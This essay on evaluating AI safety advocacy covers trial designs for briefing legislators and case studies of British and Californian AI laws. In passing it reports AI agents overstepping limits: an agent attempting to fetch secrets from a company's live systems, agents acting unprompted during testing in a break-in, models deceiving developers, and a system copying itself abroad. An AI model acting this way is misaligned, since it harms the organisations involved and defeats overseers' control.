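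LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people with knowledge of the negotiations who said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz's bill. These sources were anonymous, and they described what prompted the bill, not why the senators were ready to write one. LaCasse also reports that OpenAI emailed several congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass AI safety laws. A member of Congress who called for action on 10 September might have been reacting to Coxon, to OpenAI, or to colleagues who had already spoken.

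Voters may have mattered as well. According to figures from pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, AI's salience to voters rose as much in one week of September as over the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, Senator Mark Warner gave a simpler explanation of how Congress behaves: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

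The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claims that effective altruists planned the whole effort and used Coxon's resignation for it. Its evidence is mainly that people in the groups involved share former employers, donors and funders. Looking for such ties is a hoop test. A coordinated campaign would pass it, but so would a small field in which most people know one another. A plan written before 8 September that mentioned the resignation would be a smoking gun, but the article offers no such evidence. A campaign's opponents can have as much reason as its staff to exaggerate its influence.

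Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, as Coxon's post did. But the view count doesn't settle whether the post was part of a campaign, since a planned post can still become popular for reasons unrelated to the planning.

The public evidence supports the view that the events triggered the shift, but it doesn't show whether years of advocacy made a few leading members quicker to respond or gave the others someone to call. Campaigners could help by giving an independent evaluator their meeting records in confidence, with names, dates and the material they used. The evaluator could then interview aides whom the campaigners hadn't chosen and trace when each bill's main provisions first appeared in a draft. The shift was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Sanger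 and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, found almost no substantive response from the government in mid-September, so the change was mostly in what members said.

### How large a trial would have to be

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. If a lottery decides which politicians get a briefing, the news, the lobbyists and the election affect both groups alike, so a difference between them too large to be chance must come from the briefing. However, it is hard to find enough politicians for such a trial.

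Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. With two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For an effect of 0.08, the size that canvassers achieved on American doorsteps, n is about 2,450 per group, or 4,900 people altogether. The House of Commons has 650 members. If half of them were briefed, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.22.

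That is close to the effect that attending a session on tax letters had on Brazilian mayors, but only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. If the same share of invited MPs accepted a briefing with that effect, invited and uninvited MPs would differ by about 0.08 on average, and the researchers would again need more than 2,000 people per group. They should therefore invite everyone first and hold the lottery only among those who accept, although this leaves fewer MPs in the study.

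Surveying MPs before the trial as well as after it would reduce the number needed. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, comparing each MP's later answer with the earlier one cuts the required number by 64 per cent, to about 880 per group for an effect of 0.08. With 325 MPs in each group, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 0.22 to about 0.13. This assumes that all 650 MPs take part and answer both surveys, but some won't.

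Campaigners want MPs to talk to one another, but these conversations make it harder to measure a briefing's effect by comparing briefed MPs with the rest. Suppose 5 per cent of MPs would speak publicly about extinction anyway. Briefing half of all MPs raises this to 15 per cent among those briefed and, through conversations with colleagues, to 11 per cent among the rest. The trial would show a difference of four points, too small to detect reliably with 650 MPs, although the share across the whole House had risen from 5 to 13 per cent.

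### Trials and predictions that are feasible

Campaigners can seldom brief everyone at once, so they could draw lots to decide whom to brief first, then compare those already briefed with those still waiting. This design would be especially useful when something unexpected happens. If a campaign had randomly ordered its meetings with congressional offices in 2025 and reached half of them by 8 September 2026, an evaluator could have compared how the two halves reacted to Coxon. That would have tested whether briefings prepare politicians for a shock, which can't be tested from the public record. A single campaign's list might still be too short to detect a modest effect, so several groups would need to use the same lottery and measures.

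Trials with staff could include more people, because Congress employs thousands of aides. Researchers would have to assign whole offices to be briefed or not, since aides in the same office will tell each other what they learn. Each aide could then write a short memo on a fictional AI incident, to be graded by someone who doesn't know which offices were briefed. This would measure whether aides can recognise a warning, but not whether their bosses would listen. Participation would be a problem, since only about 100 senior aides answered the survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues.

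Trials in local councils could measure how a briefing's message spreads through conversation, which would otherwise distort the results. Researchers could randomly assign councils to have none, a quarter or three-quarters of their members briefed. If unbriefed councillors become more concerned in councils where many colleagues were briefed, the message is spreading. But members of the same council tend to think alike, so each additional member provides less information. With 45 members per council and a correlation of 0.05 between their views, a trial that compared fully briefed councils with unbriefed ones would need 3.2 times as many people as one that assigned councillors individually. Detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations would take about 1,040 councillors in each group, or roughly 23 councils. Britain has more than 300 councils. Councillors decide little about AI, though, and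 may agree with a campaigner more readily than a minister would if the minister's decision would anger a large company.

Campaigners who won't run a trial can at least register predictions. Segerie suggests that safety researchers publicly state which AI incidents they expect, so that they get credit when one happens. A campaign could similarly predict that within a month of the next serious incident, 12 of the 40 politicians it has briefed will mention loss of control, but only three of 40 similar politicians it hasn't briefed. It would name all 80 and leave the list with someone outside the campaign. A correct prediction wouldn't prove that the briefings were responsible, because the campaign might have briefed the politicians who were already most likely to speak. But with the list on record, the campaign couldn't later claim credit for politicians who weren't on it or ignore those who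 stayed silent.

Someone independent should judge a campaign's results. The Change Agency's *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy* summarises Teles and Schmitt's argument that the evaluator matters more than the formal qualities of the evaluation. An outsider who has never worked in a legislature may mistake politeness for support, but many people who know AI politics well have worked with the campaigners or hope to. A funder could pair a former senior aide who has no position on AI with a specialist in the subject, pay both directly, and agree beforehand to publish their findings.

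## Whether changed beliefs lead to better decisions

Even if evaluators could prove that a campaign changed an official's mind, they would still have to show that she then decided differently, and that her decision was better than the one she would otherwise have made. They can often settle the first point by tracing who decided what and when. The second requires a standard for good decisions, and people who disagree about AI risk tend to disagree about that standard too.

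### A prime minister's change of mind

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023, is the clearest case of a head of government coming to take the danger of AI seriously. In March of that year his government published a white paper that proposed no new law and left AI to existing regulators. In May he met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. In October he told an audience that, in the most unlikely but extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

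His new beliefs probably explain the Bletchley Park summit that November, and they help explain the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute grew out of the £100 million taskforce that the government had announced in April, before the Downing Street meeting, so some of the money would have come anyway. But the taskforce's early aims included building up British AI, and it came to focus on AI's dangers under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay warning about "God-like AI".

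Sunak's policy on legislation had not changed since March. In his October speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He had accepted that AI might be catastrophic, but not that a law would help.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their bill to align with the Trump administration. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill had still not appeared in autumn 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

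No British law requires companies to let the institute test their models, so it depends on their consent. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical specialists. Yet in October 2026 the minister for AI told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

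The institute has also influenced a later prime minister. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control over AI systems, and that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes this view to his conversations with the institute and with company leaders, and adds that he asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. If that account is right, the institute helped to make Burnham worried about AI three years after an earlier prime minister had set it up because of his own worries. An evaluation that ended in 2024 would have missed this effect.

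Burnham's response resembled Sunak's. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He did not announce a law on frontier AI.

### What happened to amendment NC12

ControlAI's attempt to get a law was amendment NC12, a new clause that Alex Sobel tabled to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026. Besides providing for shutdown orders, it would have required data centre operators to install equipment for receiving and obeying them, and to rehearse this in regular exercises. Failing to do so would have been an offence. A minister who used the power would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and an operator could have asked the High Court to overturn some of the measures. However, the clause allowed ministers to create the shutdown power without requiring them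 to. A government that disliked the idea could have accepted NC12 and never made the regulations, though it would still have had to publish a report every six months on what might cause an AI emergency.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June along with more than a dozen others, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted on only three proposals that day, not including NC12. The government defeated all three, the closest by 84 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the Lords without NC12.

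The Hugging Face break-in came a month later. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called for a kill switch in early September. The government rejected the idea within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or build it elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, citing a BBC report). This argument is poor when an AI system is attacking hospitals from a data centre in Britain, though it is a good one for models that run abroad.

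Sobel also introduced a private member's bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help.

Ministers did shift their position slightly in October. Narayan told Parliament on the 12th that they were considering how the cybersecurity bill could deal with loss of control. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, they tabled their own clause a week later to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. The clause includes part of what campaigners had wanted, since NC12 would also have made ministers study the causes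 of AI emergencies. But it is at least as close to another amendment from June, which would have required technical details of incidents involving machine-learning systems to be sent to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Miller says in *Cyber security* that the Hugging Face incident is widely seen as the reason for the new clause. The timing supports that explanation, because ministers had both proposals in June and did not act until after the break-in.

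The bill returned to the Commons on 24 November, when MPs considered the Lords' changes, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls* (2026) reports that at the end of the month the government still planned to pass it.

### A governor who agreed and vetoed the bill

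In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

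Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill applied to models based on their cost and size. Smaller models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise him. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

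Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. It leaves out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the special liability for catastrophes.

SB 53 also covers models based on the amount of computing used to train them, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed it even though it had much the same feature that he had given as his reason for the veto. His stated beliefs about the danger hardly changed between the two decisions, but the bill had become far less demanding, the experts had given him a respectable case for it, and Anthropic endorsed it. Someone trying to influence Newsom in 2025 would probably have achieved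 more by making the bill easier to comply with than by giving him another briefing on extinction.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. SB 53 gives the public no comparable right. Legislators found it easier to let people sue over a harm that newspapers had reported than over one that had not happened.

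### An accord and a pile of bills

The alarm of September 2026 quickly led to an agreement in Washington, but no law had followed by early December. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. AP reports that the accord is voluntary, and Trump describes his approach as encouraging "self-policing".

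The accord did not require Trump to change his mind about the danger, which he had called a hoax two weeks earlier. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, announced the meeting with company heads while arguing that the companies could regulate themselves. Other people's alarm may therefore have led Trump to do something he could present as an alternative to regulation. The accord had some effect, since OpenAI later cited it when giving four outside groups limited access to its systems, but it may also have made a law less likely. An evaluator could check this by looking for members of Congress who cited the accord as a reason to wait.

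In October, federal agencies added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). On 4 December, members of Congress had still not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several obstacles to AI legislation. Senators were worried about AI but had little time before the election, Republicans barely discussed the subject at a policy lunch, and several bills had too few supporters. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate for unanimous consent to a kill switch that companies would control, so one objection would have stopped him. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a full AI bill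 would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards too.

Members who agreed about the danger also disagreed about who should make the rules. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who both already believed in the risk, would have stopped states from making their own laws on AI development for three years. Some AI safety advocates opposed it for that reason, and Senator Maria Cantwell said she would not let a weak federal standard replace state laws. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes.

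Legislation on two other subjects had advanced further. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Neither measure depends on beliefs about losing control of AI.

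### Whose vote decides

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why a change of opinion in Congress often doesn't change the law. If a chamber's members are lined up from the one who most wants to regulate AI to the one who least wants to, a bill passes only if it appeals to the member whose vote completes the required majority. In the House that is normally the 218th of 435. In the Senate it is usually the 60th of 100, because it takes 60 votes to end a filibuster, an attempt to block a bill by prolonging debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or the 290th representative and the 67th senator when everyone votes.

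Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. If all of them support a bill, it needs this many Republicans:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| **The president signs it** | 0 | 4 |
| **The president vetoes it** | 31 | 11 |

The median member of each chamber is now a Democrat, and many Democrats already want rules for AI, so persuading that member may change nothing. A campaigner could win over 30 House Republicans and 10 Republican senators and still be one vote short in each chamber of overriding a veto. Persuading Trump to sign the bill would also change the outcome, and the campaigner would then need 31 fewer representatives and seven fewer senators than for an override.

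At least four Republican senators have worked on AI safety bills. Josh Hawley wants the Energy Department to test advanced systems, Kennedy wants a kill switch, and John Thune and Ted Cruz have been writing a third bill with Amy Klobuchar. Their votes would be enough to end a filibuster if all four supported the same text and no Democrat objected.

The calculation leaves out ways around a veto. A president may sign a defence bill he needs even though it contains something he dislikes. Committee chairs can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his consent, so changing the minds of a few incoming chairs could bring out facts about the companies that no briefing could. Members sometimes vote for a bill because they expect a veto and want credit for trying, so a large vote for AI regulation in 2027 would be weak evidence of what those members believe.

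In the other two cases, the head of the executive can usually block what legislators propose. A British prime minister with a large majority can defeat almost any amendment, so the 47 or so MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026 could not have passed NC12 by themselves. California's legislature can override a governor's veto with a two-thirds vote, but it has not done so since around 1980. ControlAI's plan of approaching every legislator makes most sense if the legislators then influence the few people who can block legislation, which a count of signatures doesn't measure.

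### Cities that ignored their own trials

Officials may fail to act on good evidence even when nobody opposes them. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists, to see whether the cities were using what they had tested several years earlier. Most of the trials tested a new letter, email or other message, for example to get more people to pay a bill on time. The cities had taken part in the research, so somebody in each city hall knew about it.

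Cities were using the tested messages in 27 per cent of cases. They were not much more likely to adopt a message when the evidence for it was strong. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. Cities kept about two-thirds of those changes, compared with about one in eight new messages. The researchers blame inertia. A clerk who already sends a monthly letter can keep using the improved wording, but a new mailing requires staff time and money.

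Like the Brazilian mayors' tax reminders, these were small administrative improvements, which nobody opposes. A prime minister who believed that an AI system might kill everyone would have a much stronger motive to act than a clerk with a better letter to send, but would also face opposition from companies.

The British case fits the finding about inertia. Labour's promised AI bill would have needed its own drafting team and months of parliamentary time, and it never appeared. When ministers wanted to act on AI agents, they added a clause to a bill already before Parliament. Campaigners might therefore do better to find an existing procedure, such as incident reporting for power stations, and ask officials to extend it to AI. The risk is that they will get only the rules that fit the existing procedure or bill. For example, rules about who may train a model would fit less easily into a cybersecurity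 bill than rules about hacking.

### Five ways to judge a decision

Even where belief clearly changed a decision, as with Sunak's summit, the decision may not have been a good one. Evaluators can't judge it only by whether a catastrophe follows, because if none does, the decision may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger. They need other criteria, and there are at least five.

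Experts could write down how likely they think a catastrophe is, then rate each provision of a law separately. This is quick and can happen before a bill passes. It works best for finding faults that have little to do with the size of the risk, such as a bad definition. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would be hard to test a system for that without first building it. The American bill to ban superintelligence has the opposite problem, because its criteria include two things existing AI has already done, speeding up AI research and getting into secure systems without permission. People who disagree about a ban could still agree that each definition needs work.

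A second measure is enforcement. Evaluators would check whether anyone inspects the companies, how often inspectors find violations, and whether the penalties are large enough to matter. The maximum fine under SB 53 is about one eighty-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. If there are no fines on record, every company may be complying, or nobody may be inspecting them. The White House accord can't lead to fines, so evaluators can only check whether the audits take place and what the companies do about the findings.

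A third is whether a measure survives a change of government. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Britain's institute, founded the same autumn, has outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party. Durability makes a good measure more valuable, but bad laws can last too, which is Dean Ball's main reason for not wanting to pass any AI laws yet.

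Serious incidents provide a fourth test, and the Hugging Face break-in was one. On a plain reading, neither NC12 nor SB 53 would clearly have covered it. NC12 applies to AI systems available to many people in Britain or to operators of essential services, but OpenAI was still testing its agents, and in another country. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligence on British soil, but an unreleased system seems to fall outside the amendment's definition of an emergency. SB 53, as passed, counts loss of control as a reportable incident when it causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it under a separate heading for models that deceive their developer, but that could have been disputed.

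The voluntary American practices from October fit the incident best because they deal with agents that do things during training and testing that nobody told them to do. But they were written after the incident, which is a fair test only of rules written before it. Even for those rules, a single incident can't show how they would perform in a different one.

Finally, evaluators could ask skilled forecasters how likely AI agents are to do serious damage to outsiders by the end of 2028 if a certain law passes, and how likely if it fails. Asked this way, the question is misleading because Congress is more likely to pass a strict law after a frightening accident. Forecasters may therefore expect more accidents if the law passes, even if they think it would help. A better version would ask them to compare the law passing by one vote with it failing by one vote. The two estimates may still differ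 by only one or two percentage points, much less than forecasters disagree about the risk itself.

### The same law with opposite scores

Such judgements can differ widely, as they do over the British government's October clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, who works for the security company HelmGuard, thinks it addresses very little of the problem. It would let the government gather information after an AI agent causes an incident through "loss of oversight or control", but would not require companies to report near misses. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but because this caused no incident, HelmGuard would not have had to report it. When an MP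 asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

Smith and Miller disagree partly about what the clause does, and lawyers could help settle that question. People who agree about a law's effects can still reach opposite verdicts on it if, like Segerie and Ball, they differ on how likely a catastrophe is.

Two people who differ in this way might judge the measures from Britain and California like this:

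| Measure | Someone who expects loss of control within years | Someone who thinks it very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Weak, because a company can publish a poor plan and follow it | Good, because it costs little and leaves companies free |
| **NC12** | Useful, but too late if the system has copied itself abroad | Risky, because a minister could close a business by mistake |
| **Sobel's ban** | The best of the four | The worst, because it gives up large benefits to avoid a remote danger |
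| **AI Security Institute** | Good, unless ministers treat it as a substitute for a law | Good, because it also finds ordinary security flaws |

A single average score would hide this pattern. Publishing the scores next to each rater's estimate of the risk would be more useful, because a minister could then see what raters who share her view of the danger recommend. She could also look for measures that both groups rate well. Independent testing is the best candidate among these cases, since it helps against hackers whether or not an AI system ever escapes control. It can also show which group is closer to the truth.
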